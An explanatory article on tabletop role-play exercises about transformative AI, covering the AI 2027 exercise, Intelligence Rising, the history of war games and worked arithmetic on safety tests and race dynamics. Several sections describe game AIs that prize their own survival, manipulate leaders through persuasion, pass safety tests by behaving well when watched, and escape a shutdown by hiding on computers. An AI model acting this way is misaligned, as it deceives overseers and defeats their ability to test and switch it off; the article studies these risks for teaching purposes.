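# Tabletop exercises as a way to teach newcomers about transformative AI and its risks

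## What is a tabletop exercise about transformative AI, and where did the idea come from?

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated session in which people talk through or role-play decisions in an imagined situation. In a tabletop exercise about transformative AI, the situation is a near future in which AI systems match and then exceed human ability, and participants play governments, AI companies and sometimes the AI itself. Sessions tend to last about four hours and cover from about a year to more than a decade of imagined time.

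The *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, run by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance at a local community space, follows a common pattern. The game starts in January 2028, when a leading American company has just built an AI that works like a remote employee and writes code as well as the company's best engineers. The roles are the US government, China, the company's leadership, its safety team, the press and public, and the AIs. Each turn takes about half an hour and represents one to three months. The facilitator, who plays "Reality", decides what happens in the rest of the world and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain.

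Players' decisions depend on their roles. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) lists moves from about 30 sessions of an earlier game. Players regulated AI or broke up technology companies, lured researchers from one country to another, negotiated over data and hardware, and spied on each other. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, published in June 2025 in his newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes a game with a dozen people around a conference table. One played the US President, another a chief of staff, and one man represented the whole field of AI safety. Adler played the AI. A dice roll determined its values, and it preferred its own survival to the good of humanity whenever the two conflicted.

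The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit forecasting group that designed the exercise in both Montréal and Adler's account, describes the usual endings on its *About Us* page. Most sessions end with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, which does what people intended in some sessions but not in others. Every session includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few include a world war. Other games end more quietly. Avin and his co-authors reproduce the final state of a Cambridge game whose three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By 2035 unemployment was 17.1 per cent, a basic income kept most people content, and China was preparing a small city on Mars. Newspapers reported that somebody had built an AI with general human-level ability, and their sources were between 25 and 75 per cent confident that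 it was safe.

### The basic terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story and published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, predicts that superhuman AI will have a larger effect than that within a decade. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term differently, reserving "transformative AI" for changes on the scale of electricity and "radically transformative AI" for larger changes.

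Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In *AI 2027* it takes one year. The AIs can do most of a research engineer's job at the start of 2027 and are better than every human at every task by the end, though the authors thought the change could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower.

An AI system is misaligned when its goals differ from those its developers intended. Adler's character is an example, though he adds that it was not evil. Training had given it goals slightly different from the ones its makers wanted, and the difference mattered only when the AI had to choose. Like many researchers, Adler believes that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably behave as people want.

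Race dynamics are the pressure on rivals to move faster and spend less on safety because each fears being overtaken. In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its AI for AI research to beat China and its domestic competitors. OpenBrain's security is only typical of a fast-growing technology company, and Chinese intelligence plans to steal the model.

The facilitator runs the session, tells players what happens and usually decides the results of their actions. This decision-making is called adjudication and can rest on judgement, fixed rules, dice or a mixture. For instance, if the US government announces that it is nationalising an AI company, someone has to decide whether it succeeds and how much that slows the company's research. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, three of whom facilitate the game they describe, acknowledge that they did not all rule on nationalisations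 the same way.

In a free-form game, players may attempt anything and the facilitator judges the result. In *On Free-Form Gaming*, a guide from the American research institute RAND, Jones (1985) contrasts this with the traditional war game, where players can't just write down what they want to do but must put their moves into a form that a formula can process. After play, participants hold a debrief to discuss what happened, why, and what carries over to the real world. In Avin and colleagues' debriefs, the facilitator revealed whatever had stayed secret, and players judged how well they had served their role's goals and recorded any rulings they disagreed with.

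People can also explore a possible future without playing it out. A written scenario is a story about one possible future that people read from beginning to end. The best-known example about transformative AI is *AI 2027*, which has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which it slows. In scenario planning, people write several contrasting futures and test plans against each, as the oil company Shell did around the oil crisis of 1973.

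People use "tabletop exercise" to mean different things. The EA Forum's *Tabletop exercises* entry uses the older sense, an informal meeting in which members of an emergency team talk through their roles. Gruetzemacher and colleagues place it between the decision game, where people answer questions about a prompt for an hour or two, and the full-scale wargame, which can run for a week and take a year to prepare. An exercise about AI also doesn't have to be about transformative AI. The Australian National AI Centre's *Test your scenario facilitator guide* (2026) offers hour-long exercises for businesses on what can go wrong when they introduce AI systems without clear oversight. These exercises share the Montréal session's format but deal with AI that an office might buy today.

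### Why the subject attracts games

Nobody has lived through an AI takeoff, so there are no past cases to study, and no government can stage one at full scale for practice. The outcome would also depend largely on how rivals respond to each other, which is hard to work out alone. *AI 2027* calls its own task impossible, comparing it to predicting how a third world war would go, but argues that the attempt is worthwhile for the same reason that the US military games out a conflict over Taiwan.

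Avin and colleagues make the case more systematically. Drawing on earlier writers on role-play and forecasting, they give five conditions under which the method suits a subject:

- key outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several agents;
- the options open to those agents are ambiguous or poorly known;
- many complex organisations may have to work together;
- people expect large changes;
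- the decision makers are in conflict.

Forecasters could extrapolate from the past if only small changes were coming, and an analyst could study a single actor if that actor controlled the outcome. AI development meets all five conditions reasonably well, at least given how companies and states behave now.

Experiments give the general idea some support. Avin and colleagues cite work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who asked people to forecast decisions in conflicts. Both experts and novices did badly when merely told to imagine themselves in the other person's position. Groups who played the roles and interacted with each other came much closer to what the real parties had decided.

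This is weaker support for AI games than it may look. Forecasts of those conflicts could be checked against real outcomes, and a game about superhuman AI has none yet. The parties to those conflicts were also people. Jones recommends free-form gaming for confrontations in which players already know something about the actors and how they operate. Players can know that about the White House or a technology company, but they can know much less about a system smarter than they are. Adler says the plans he made as the AI were probably all worse than those of a real superintelligence. The argument from rivalry therefore holds best for the human actors, and for the months before the AI becomes the strongest player.

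### Teaching, research and rehearsal

People run these exercises to teach the players something, to give analysts ideas or evidence about how events could unfold, or to let officials rehearse decisions they might one day have to make. These three purposes are easy to confuse because the exercises look much the same.

The distinction is as old as political gaming. Goldhamer and Speier (1959), in *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, wrote that the method educated players, tested strategies ahead of real events, and identified problems for further research. In the same year, Bloomfield (1959), in *Political Gaming*, a paper for the US Army War College, separated teaching from research and policy planning. He reported that practitioners widely agreed that the clearest successes were educational, while the value of games for planning was much more controversial. He largely dismissed the idea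 that a game could predict the future. However, his evidence for the educational success was the enthusiasm of players and instructors, and people can enjoy a game without learning much from it.

Teaching and research also call for different players. Bloomfield thought that a game had little or no educational value for experienced practitioners, because it showed them tensions they already knew from their work. Jones held that a study game was worthless without such people, and that a game without knowledgeable players was at best a training game. If both are right, newcomers stand to learn the most from an exercise, but their play is the least useful for predicting the future. First-year students who start a war over Taiwan in a game may learn from it, but their decision is little reason to revise an estimate of the chance of war.

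The test of a rehearsal is whether officials would handle a real crisis better afterwards. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three sessions, run with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila, in which fifteen to twenty senior officials at a time played Cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released a freely downloadable model that was just as capable and had few safeguards, and the measures that the ministers had relied on in the first turn stopped working.

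Games often mix these aims. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge wants its game, *Intelligence Rising*, to make radically transformative AI feel more plausible, to pass on lessons from research on AI governance, and to show researchers how players think. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the same game as mainly a teaching tool, but they also draw strategic lessons about AI from it. The AI Futures Project says its exercise has informed its own thinking and that of many participants.

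The following sections are about teaching newcomers, people who have neither worked on nor studied the risks of advanced AI. Most of the records, however, are of people who were not newcomers. Of the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues review, at least 39 included some players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and in at least 25 these players were the majority.

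### From war games to AI games

Military wargames go back to Prussia in the late eighteenth century. Political versions, in which players act as governments and can use diplomacy, mostly date from the twentieth. Bloomfield traces them to Germany in the early 1930s, when the Wehrmacht Academy brought officers, politicians and businessmen together for large annual games. He also traces them to Japan, having heard that planners there used what they called "table-top maneuvers" in the summer of 1941 to play through the coming attack on the United States.

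Today's AI exercises descend directly from games played at RAND. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) recounts that social scientists there played a free-form Cold War game four times between February 1955 and April 1956, and that the model spread to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the State Department. Jones, who was at RAND in those years, credits the economist Thomas Schelling with a variant that combined military forces and politics in the same crisis. According to a RAND brochure, the idea of a hotline between Washington and Moscow came from a 1961 game. The "Day After" method that RAND used for the FlowGPT sessions dates from the 1990s.

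This line of AI exercises began in July 2017, when Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Shahar Avin, a researcher at CSER, tried a three-person role-play about AI strategy. CSER records that it "did not end well". For about two years, Avin and his colleagues ran the game in free form, with players choosing their own roles and a facilitator deciding everything else. In late summer 2019, a five-day design workshop in Oxford produced the first structured version, Intelligence Rising, which added a chart of AI technologies for players to unlock. By early 2020 they had held more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 participants. The game moved online in 2020 because of the pandemic and returned to in-person play in 2022, when a charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, took over its development.

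Daniel Kokotajlo, who now directs the AI Futures Project, proposed another design in an early online post. It was a role-playing game like Dungeons & Dragons in which the players act as an AI secretly trying to take over the world, and a game master plays everyone who might stop it. Players could stop the clock and confer for as long as they liked, to represent how fast an AI thinks. They could also spend tokens to undo a move that had gone wrong, to represent better judgement. Kokotajlo hoped that a popular game of this kind would end the belief that people can always switch an AI off. A reader replied that Avin and others already had a simulation worth learning from. Avin's early games focused on rivalry between states and companies, while Kokotajlo's took the AI's point of view. The exercise that his organisation later built can cover both.

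That exercise informed *AI 2027*, which reports drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The project's figures are not quite consistent. One passage on its *About Us* page gives "more than a dozen" exercises behind the scenario, with hundreds of participants, and another gives over 30 iterations in all. Players have included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers, and journalists.

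AI companies, think tanks and student groups were playing these games before *AI 2027* appeared. The 43 games of Intelligence Rising run between September 2020 and July 2024 included four for AI companies, seven for think tanks or other non-governmental organisations, seven in university courses and six for student groups. In October 2024, the post *It is time to start war gaming for AGI* called for more such work, and a commenter knew of at least two existing efforts to run takeoff exercises with decision makers.

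In 2025 and 2026, more organisations began to run exercises, and the subjects widened. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) reports on a crisis simulation about AI and national security, held at a Johns Hopkins symposium in Washington that April. In September, 19 leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw for the *AGI animals wargame*, to test whether their campaigning methods would survive fast AI progress and geopolitical stress. During the game, great-power moves and food shortages kept pushing animal welfare aside. *Rehearsing the Future* describes a free digital exercise from 2025 about election misinformation rather than takeoff, designed for wider communities than the usual expert groups. For one of its retreats, Contrary Research built a game based on the world of *AI 2027*, with five teams, no dice and an AI as game master.

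## What happens in a session, from briefing to debrief?

The AI Futures Project designed its exercise to take 8 to 14 people about four hours. A session opens with a briefing on the state of the world, followed by several rounds in which players act and the facilitator rules on the results. It closes with a discussion of how things turned out. Session lengths vary widely. One player described attending a session of more than six hours in a comment on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a game designer's post about exercises for larger groups. A meetup group in Munich announced a quick version for up to 20 people, with ten-minute turns that each represented one month.

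### The starting situation

In the version the project described alongside *AI 2027*, play starts in April 2027. An American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human. China has stolen the AI's weights, the file of numbers that training produces, which anyone with enough chips can use to run a copy. Both countries are now using the system to speed up their research.

The designers chose this date for the players to take over because it was the last point in their scenario that felt to them anywhere close to a robust prediction. They thought major government intervention was unlikely before a company had automated the work of a research engineer. They also doubted that any company would soon have security good enough to keep China out. They expected governments to consider extreme moves after April 2027, and those are much harder to forecast.

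The scenario for the 2026 session in Montréal began nine months later, in January 2028, with the AI that works like a remote employee. The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance described this AI as matching human experts on a growing range of tasks, and its announcement did not mention a stolen model. The scenario probably began later because time had passed and expectations had changed. In November 2025 the AI Futures Project added a note to *AI 2027* saying that 2027 had been its most likely year for AI with general human-level ability, and that its median estimates had been somewhat later.

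A late start keeps the session short but limits what players can achieve. One group began about nine months before superintelligence, which left three to nine turns of one to three months each. In that game, China wanted an international agreement to pause AI but had very little time to win over other countries.

### Who plays what

A group of a dozen has more players than there are main roles, so some roles go to several players, as the US government did in Adler's session. The facilitator plays the remaining roles.

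The Montréal community asks players to build the most plausible future they can as a group, rather than to win by collecting points. Each player therefore acts as their government or company realistically would, given what it knows and wants. Someone who personally favours a pause in AI development may have to oppose one during the exercise.

Playing a role realistically takes knowledge. The organisers of Adler's session selected participants for their roles and expected them to draw on their experience in fields such as AI and national security. Newcomers don't have that experience. The Montréal community recommended reading *AI 2027* beforehand, and the Munich group asked participants to spend at least ten minutes with it at home. In ten minutes a newcomer can learn who the characters are, but hardly how a Chinese leader or a head of AI safety would think about a stolen model.

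The AI is the hardest role to imagine one person playing, because by this stage the world would contain thousands or millions of copies of different AI systems. Having one player is easier to defend because computing power is very unevenly spread. In one session, copies of the leading company's AI made up about a fifth of all AIs at the start and slightly more than half at one point. Five groups of AIs controlled roughly nine-tenths of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people, so the player could concentrate on those five and treat the rest as minor troublemakers.

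### What the dice decide

Adler rolled dice for his character's values before he did anything else. The roll represents real uncertainty about whether the developers of the first powerful AI will get lucky with its goals. It gave Adler a motive, self-preservation, but he had to decide how to pursue it. An AI that wants to survive could hide, bargain, make itself indispensable or try to seize power. A roll can also produce a mix of good and bad goals. In a later session, the AI strongly sought power but accepted some ethical limits. One of its goals was to follow its specification, the document in which a company sets out how its AI should behave. The group used the one OpenAI has published. The AI put principles such as human rights above obedience to its system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before anyone starts talking to it. When a power struggle broke out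 inside an American AI company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write those instructions.

The player of the AI knows its goals from the first minutes, while the other players have to guess them. They would learn little from the roll if they all knew the result, since they would already have the answer that their safety tests are supposed to find. In the session with the power-seeking AI, the American companies tested their system and failed to detect that it was misaligned, so at least in that game, the players running the companies were not acting on knowledge of its goals.

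### A round, step by step

A round usually begins with news of what the AI can now do. In Adler's session, these abilities grew at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, whose story of a fictional company shows what such news might contain. The company's AI first makes its research on better training methods 50 per cent faster. The next model triples the pace. The safety team then finds that this model, if it escaped, might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection, though the team can't tell whether it would try to.

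A briefing like this gives the players different reasons to act. The company's leaders have a tool that could put them further ahead, while their safety team has reason to slow down. China has a better model to steal. The US government may be learning for the first time that a private company has such a dangerous model.

Players then talk, often in private and in several places at once. They can make deals, threaten each other or agree on a story for the press. The AI can take part in many of these conversations, because presidents and chief executives can't do without its advice once it is good enough. In the session with the power-seeking AI, the AIs used every conflict between humans to advance their own goal, and they came close to running the world through persuasion well before they were superhuman at persuading people. One player doubted afterwards that real AIs would be as persuasive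 as those in the game.

After the talks, players declare what their characters do. Many actions, such as a company announcing a new safety policy, take effect without a ruling. The facilitator has to step in when an action depends on something outside the player's control or when another player resists it. For example, a player can have their government order an attack on a rival's data centres, but the facilitator rules on whether it succeeds.

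The results change what everyone can do next. In one game, conventional missiles destroyed data centres holding much of the world's computing power. This made Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, even more important, because a month of its production was now a larger share of the remaining computing power. This followed from the ruling on the missiles without any special rule, and the players had to deal with it.

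The facilitator has very little time for such reasoning. If a dozen players shared a half-hour round equally, each would have two and a half minutes to cover briefing, talks, declaration and ruling. Talks can run in parallel, but the facilitator mostly has to make rulings one at a time. The player who recalled the session of more than six hours wished for accurate responses to people's creative strategies and felt that the facilitator's quick, improvised decisions had limited the game. That player thought they had learned about as much from a different, 90-minute AI game.

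After the rulings, the facilitator moves the game forward one to three months and describes a more capable AI. A session of three to four hours has room for at most six to eight rounds, and fewer once the opening briefing and closing discussion are included. Five rounds would cover five to fifteen months of game time. By the last round, players may be making decisions about a system far more capable than the one they started with, after only two or three hours of play.

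### Why the human players stay unsure

The company's players can test their AI before they rely on it, but passing a test may be only weak evidence that the AI is trustworthy.

Suppose that one AI in three is aligned and the rest are misaligned. The company has a safety test that 95 per cent of aligned systems pass. Misaligned systems often behave well when they are being watched, and 50 per cent of them pass too. Now imagine 300 AIs. Of the 100 aligned ones, 95 pass, and of the 200 misaligned ones, 100 pass. That makes 195 passes, of which 95 come from aligned systems:

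P(aligned | pass) = (1/3 × 0.95) / (1/3 × 0.95 + 2/3 × 0.50) ≈ 0.49

A successful test raises the chance that the company's AI is aligned from 33 per cent to about 49 per cent, which still leaves the company's leaders with roughly even odds.

They would have learned much more from a failed test. Only 5 of the 105 systems that fail are aligned, so a failure lowers the chance of alignment from 33 per cent to about 5 per cent. The company would have good reason to stop, although its leaders might be tempted to call the failure a false alarm if a rival were close behind.

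More testing helps only if the new test can catch something the old one missed. If each system's second result were independent of its first, a second pass would raise the chance of alignment to about 64 per cent. But misaligned systems may pass the first test because they recognise tests and behave accordingly, and then they'll probably recognise the second one too. If exactly the same systems pass every time, the chance stays at 49 per cent however often the company repeats the test.

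The session with the power-seeking AI had a related problem. The companies tested mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI's ethical limits would have ruled out anyway, so it could pass without deceiving anyone. In the invented example, a test that every misaligned system passes would leave the company's estimate almost unchanged, at about 32 per cent.

These numbers also help explain why players with the same information argue. A safety team can point out that the AI is more likely than not to be misaligned. A chief executive can reply that the test improved the odds, that a rival may release a worse system within months, and that no test is likely to bring certainty in time. Both have the arithmetic right, but they disagree about how bad each outcome would be and what their rivals will do while they wait.

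The actual dice may use quite different odds from the example. If nine in ten AIs were aligned to begin with, the same successful test would raise the chance that the AI is aligned to about 94 per cent, and many players would reasonably go ahead. How frightening a session feels therefore depends a lot on the starting odds the designers choose.

### How games end

*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a post from the newsletter *The Real AI*, gives a participant's account of how one session ended. The session took place in Washington, and the players included well-known AI thinkers and current or former government officials. In the game, the AI went openly rogue, which was about as clear a warning as the players could get. They responded by shutting AI down internationally and unplugging all the servers.

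They still lost. The shutdown took a few months, and by then a very capable AI had escaped and was hiding on a few computers. At the end, most players agreed that the AI would find some way to expand its power, perhaps by hacking or manipulating people.

The players judged that the final takeover would happen rather than playing it out. People who know the classic arguments about AI risk may be quicker than others to reach that judgement. A group that doubted how much an AI could do from a few hidden computers might have called the same position a narrow human victory. The earlier part of the game illustrates more concretely that an order to unplug every server takes time to carry out, and that an AI can use that time to escape.

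The participant suspected that the shutdown had weakened the human side, because the players had also switched off every AI that might have fought the rogue one. But keeping those AIs running would also have been dangerous. To compete with a rogue superintelligence, they might have needed to be extremely capable and free to act faster than humans could supervise them. The players would then have been giving power to AIs whose goals they also couldn't verify.

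The AI Futures Project has also tried variants in which one government is more worried about AI and more competent than the exercise's designers expect. In one, the US government led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. This variant resembled *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that illustrates the project's recommendations to American policymakers. In another, China was the worried and competent government while everyone else behaved as usual, and the AIs won easily.

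One player attributed the contrast to bargaining power. If the United States proposes a pause, China knows the alternative is probably an American victory in the race, so it has good reason to accept any deal that gives it a share of the benefits. China has much less to offer an American government that isn't worried about losing control of AI and already has more computing power. In the game, China couldn't persuade even economic partners such as Brazil to support its proposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

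Kokotajlo, the project's director, thought China could have played more boldly and pushed for a deal earlier. He wanted to try the variant again to see whether China could win. This kind of disagreement is useful after a game, because players can't tell from a single session how much of the result came from the difficulty of a position and how much from the skill of the person playing it. For the same reason, the result doesn't prove that China can never lead a pause.

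Players at some sessions agree to the Chatham House Rule, which lets them report what they heard but not who said it or who was there. This may make officials and company staff more willing to speak freely. It also means that much of the public record consists of partial accounts by players who chose to write about their game, and they had most reason to do so if it was dramatic or changed how they thought.

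### How many sessions there have been, and who can run one

The AI Futures Project counts over 30 sessions that it ran itself, so the total including independent groups may be higher. According to a list of the project's work published by SHRM, the American association for human resources professionals, more than 200 people have taken part in the exercise. The two figures are consistent, since 30 sessions of 8 to 14 people would have 240 to 420 places and some people play more than once.

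Anyone who wants to hold a session can use a form on the project's website to ask to run the exercise themselves or have the project's staff run it. The website describes the opening situation, the group size and the typical endings, but not the rules. Commenters on two separate posts asked for the rules, and one who hoped to turn the exercise into a computer game complained that the public summary revealed too little about its mechanics. The missing rules are mainly an inconvenience for teachers, but a more serious problem for anyone trying to judge the exercise, because outsiders can't check how likely the dice are to produce a misaligned AI or what guidance facilitators receive.

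In 2025 the project advertised for a developer to build an online version. According to the advertisement, *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, language models could play the other characters, so a person could take part without a facilitator. The project expected the online game to look and feel very different from a session in a room but to teach similar things, and it eventually wanted millions of people to play through a takeoff.

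Readers offered playtesters, music and programming help. One advised the team to support several players from the start, because a single-player game would be hard to convert later. This would let any mix of people and language models fill the roles.

There is no sign that the online version has come out. None of the post titles in the AI Futures Project's *Sitemap* for 2025 announces it, and the project's current staff page lists tabletop exercises among its managing director's duties but has nothing about an online game. A newcomer who wants to play apparently still needs a free afternoon, other people to play with and a facilitator.

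## How do the rules turn assumptions about AI into consequences?

The AI Futures Project doesn't publish the rules of its exercise, but the designers of Intelligence Rising have described much of their game in two papers and a set of slides for players. Readers can take one of the rules they describe and ask what someone would have to believe about the real world to choose it. This is useful for teaching because newcomers who see, for example, a government lose control of a company in a game can't easily tell whether real governments would have the same trouble or whether the designers made it likely.

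### Four teams, two actions

Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play a technology company from each country. The companies are Alphabet and Tencent in *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the slides for Intelligence Rising players. The designers had tried many other roles in free-form games, from the United Nations to advocacy groups. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recall that teams had little to do and rarely affected the outcome unless they did advanced AI research or directly governed it. Four teams are therefore enough only if a few powerful organisations will steer AI. Start-ups appear as surprise events, which the designers consider a weakness because small companies have led much of the most innovative work in AI.

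All teams commit to their moves before they know what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then resolves the moves together. Each round represents two years. If a company starts a dangerous project, a government that finds out normally has to wait until the next round to respond. Real governments can react faster, but they too must often decide without knowing what their rivals are doing.

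Teams may attempt almost anything, but each gets only two policy actions per round, which makes attention scarce. An American government that uses one action on re-election and the other on unemployment has none left for AI safety. In one online game, the United States and China had agreed to stop most research into more capable AI. The American players then let Alphabet develop cyber weapons in breach of the agreement, and Alphabet used the opportunity to pursue AI with general human-level ability. The Americans had already used both actions, and they didn't respond in the two minutes they had left.

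At least one of the two actions must be public, so a team can hide only part of its policy. Teams can also do research in secret, and the facilitator resolves hidden moves privately. These rules build in the assumption that countries and companies can't fully verify what their rivals are doing. Economic theory gives some reason to think secrecy matters. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace.

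Newcomers can misunderstand these rules. In the online game, Alphabet's player wanted to do the forbidden research in secret but didn't understand how secret actions worked, and so did it openly. China responded with military and cyber attacks. An observer could easily have taken the mistake for a bold strategy.

### Power, research and dice

Each team has scores for soft power, hard power, cyber power and budget. Soft power helps it influence opinion, attract researchers and pass laws, while hard power is military. Teams use cyber power to hack others or defend themselves, and they can spend money to strengthen any of the three. The rules score companies and states on the same scales, which is a strong assumption because it lets a company with enough soft power resist its own government.

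Every round, each team must also assign all its AI talent (researchers, data and computing power) to research. Research follows a technology tree, a chart of which AI advances must come before others. The top level, level 4, contains two systems that count as radically transformative. One is AGI, which in the game means a single AI that pursues goals. The other is comprehensive AI services, or CAIS, a collection of AI services that together cover a very wide range of work.

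In sample cards from the Intelligence Rising slides, researching a general language model gives a team one extra point of talent. The team can then develop a product that continues a user's text, which adds a point of budget, or automated propaganda, which adds a point of soft power. The extra talent helps with the next advance, so an early lead tends to grow. Gruetzemacher and colleagues based this rule on what they saw in 2019, when DeepMind's breakthroughs attracted more researchers who could make further breakthroughs. They later added a separate rule for computing power at a participant's request.

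Dice decide whether research succeeds. In the 2019 version that Avin and colleagues describe, a team rolls one die for each point of talent on a project. In the slides, a five or a six on a six-sided die is a success. If one success is enough, a project with n dice has this chance of working:

P(success) = 1 − (2/3)^n

One die gives a 33 per cent chance of a breakthrough, three dice give 70 per cent and six give 91 per cent. Each extra point of talent raises the chance by less than the one before, and no amount makes a breakthrough certain. A team with six points can put them all into one project or split them evenly between two, each with a 70 per cent chance. Its chance of at least one breakthrough is 91 per cent either way, but splitting also gives it roughly even odds of getting both. Under this version of the rule, teams have reason to explore several paths at once unless they urgently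 need one particular technology.

Some AI products also bring "concerns", harmful side effects such as misinformation. These lower global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10, until players deal with them. Companies' research can speed up as they gain talent, but governments still get only two actions per round. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they intended companies to race ahead and governments to have to deal with the results, unless governments regulate early or invest in foresight. When a government falls behind in the game, it illustrates a plausible problem, but one the designers built into the rules.

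### Why progress is so fast

The designers made AI progress faster in the game than their own median estimate, the pace they thought real progress was as likely to exceed as to fall short of. They wanted players to come away thinking that progress might be faster than they had expected. The faster pace also made the roles easier to play, because few people could realistically play an American president in 2070. If transformative AI arrives within a few rounds, the world's politics can stay roughly as players know them.

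Avin and colleagues wrote in 2020 that a fast timeline made the game more dramatic and suited role-play, which works best with large changes. They added that decision makers needed to prepare for such changes if they might come within decades. They acknowledged that experts disagreed widely about timing and said they stressed the game's bias towards speed in every debrief.

The designers didn't choose the game's pace as a forecast, though they later found it surprisingly close to real events. Players need to be told this, because a game in which AGI arrives in 2034 is no evidence that it will arrive then.

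The fast pace also limits what players can achieve. The slides allow four to six rounds, so a team gets 8 to 12 policy actions in about a decade. If AGI took twice as many rounds to reach, a government would have twice as many chances to negotiate a treaty or respond to a concern. Some of the helplessness players feel therefore comes from the choice of timeline, even if every other rule is realistic.

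### From free play to a policy tree

In the early free-form games, the results depended on the facilitator's understanding of the world. Before some sessions, the facilitator spent 15 to 30 minutes with each player working out their role. Players were supposed to be realistic without being too cautious. As a rule of thumb, one action in ten should be something the real actor would have only a 10 per cent chance of doing.

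Because the games had no fixed rules, they touched on an unusually wide range of topics, including religion, social robots and the environment as well as espionage and arms races. But the designers found it hard to identify patterns across such different games, and the format needed an expert facilitator.

The structured 2019 version had eight fixed characters: a president and a defence chief for each country, and a chief executive and a head of the AI lab for each company. It also introduced the technology tree, the limited talent and a measure of "world chaos", which later became global stability. CSER reports that fixed rules made sessions more consistent, let a wider range of people take part fully and required less expertise from the facilitator.

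Players lost the freedom to choose any role, and the technology tree gave them an overwhelming number of options as they unlocked more technologies. Some chose at random, some settled quickly for something good enough, and others fixed on one distant technology. Avin and colleagues thought this overload might reflect a real problem, since rapid progress could overwhelm real decision makers too. Some players ignored the system and invented their own products or organisations.

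The 2020 online version reduced the tree to two lanes, one for progress in language and in modelling the world, and the other for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Players could follow this more easily, but it left out many of the routes that research might take. The game ran mainly on Google Slides and the chat service Discord, so groups no longer had to meet in one place. But people were less engaged and less creative online, and facilitators found it harder to follow many private conversations at once.

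This version also set formal conditions for winning. According to the slides, a team wins if it safely develops AGI or CAIS, or if one of its powers, including its budget, stays three points above the next highest for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or someone develops a transformative system without sufficient safety measures. CSER says the development team added victory conditions and concerns to keep the game focused on its educational aims and make it easier to evaluate.

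Clear victory conditions give newcomers a goal, but they also change how players treat one another. In the free-form game, a player could decide that their country's main interest was a stable world. Under the new rules, a team could either gain a decisive advantage or lose along with everyone else, with no formal way to share a victory. One American player in the online game was disturbed by how easily a slim chance of winning had overcome a wish to cooperate, and wanted a version that all the teams could win together.

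In 2023 the designers added a policy tree, which brings research on governing advanced AI into the game. This should help government players who can't think of an effective regulation, though a list of policies may narrow what they try. Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded games with this tree from their review of 43 games, so the patterns they report come from games where governments had to invent their own policies.

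Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes the same basic design. The game still typically has four teams, including companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, and can add another if there are more players. It takes four to five hours. An abridged version takes about three, but Gruetzemacher told Axios that the team had tried hard to shorten the game and that "it just doesn't work".

### A toy race

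An invented example shows how much depends on the rules for winning. Companies A and B each have 6 research points a turn, and each needs 12 points of capability to finish its system. A puts 3 points into capability and 3 into safety every turn, so it finishes after 4 turns with 12 points of safety work. B puts all 6 into capability, so it finishes with no safety work after 2 turns, when A is only halfway to finishing.

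Whether B has gained by racing depends on the rewards. Suppose a system with 12 points of safety work is always safe, and a system with none is safe 70 per cent of the time. If the company that finishes first has a safe system, it scores 10 and its rival scores 2, because the rival has lost the market but avoided a catastrophe. If the system is unsafe, both score 0. If the companies finish together, a coin toss decides whose system the world adopts.

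If both companies split their points, each can expect (10 + 2) / 2 = 6. If B races and A doesn't, B can expect 0.7 × 10 = 7 and A only 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. If both race, each can expect 0.7 × 6 = 4.2. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because racing is better for each company whatever the other does, yet both end up with 4.2 when they could have had 6.

In one variant of the rules, finishing first brings no prize, and both companies score 6 if the first system is safe. In another, an inspector blocks the release of any system with fewer than 12 points of safety work. The table gives one company's expected score.

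| Rule | Both split | It races, rival splits | It splits, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize for finishing first | 6 | 7 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| No prize for finishing first | 6 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Safety required before release | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Without the prize, a company that races against a careful rival lowers its own score from 6 to 4.2. It no longer has a reason to race, even if it expects its rival to race. But being careful doesn't protect it from a rival that races anyway, out of habit or mistrust.

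With the inspector, B needs 24 points, which takes 4 turns in any order, so it gains nothing by starting with capability. But the inspector must be able to stop B from releasing its system, because from the end of turn 2 B has one that works but is unsafe. B might be tempted to release it early, or someone might steal it.

Intelligence Rising already makes safety a condition of winning, but the dice roll that tests the system comes only after a team has chosen to deploy it. The game is therefore closer to the top row of the table than to the bottom one. The slides also don't specify how much worse a catastrophe is than a rival's victory. A player who treats them as equally bad changes the 2 in the example to 0, which makes racing more attractive. Racing against a careful rival then brings 7 instead of 5.

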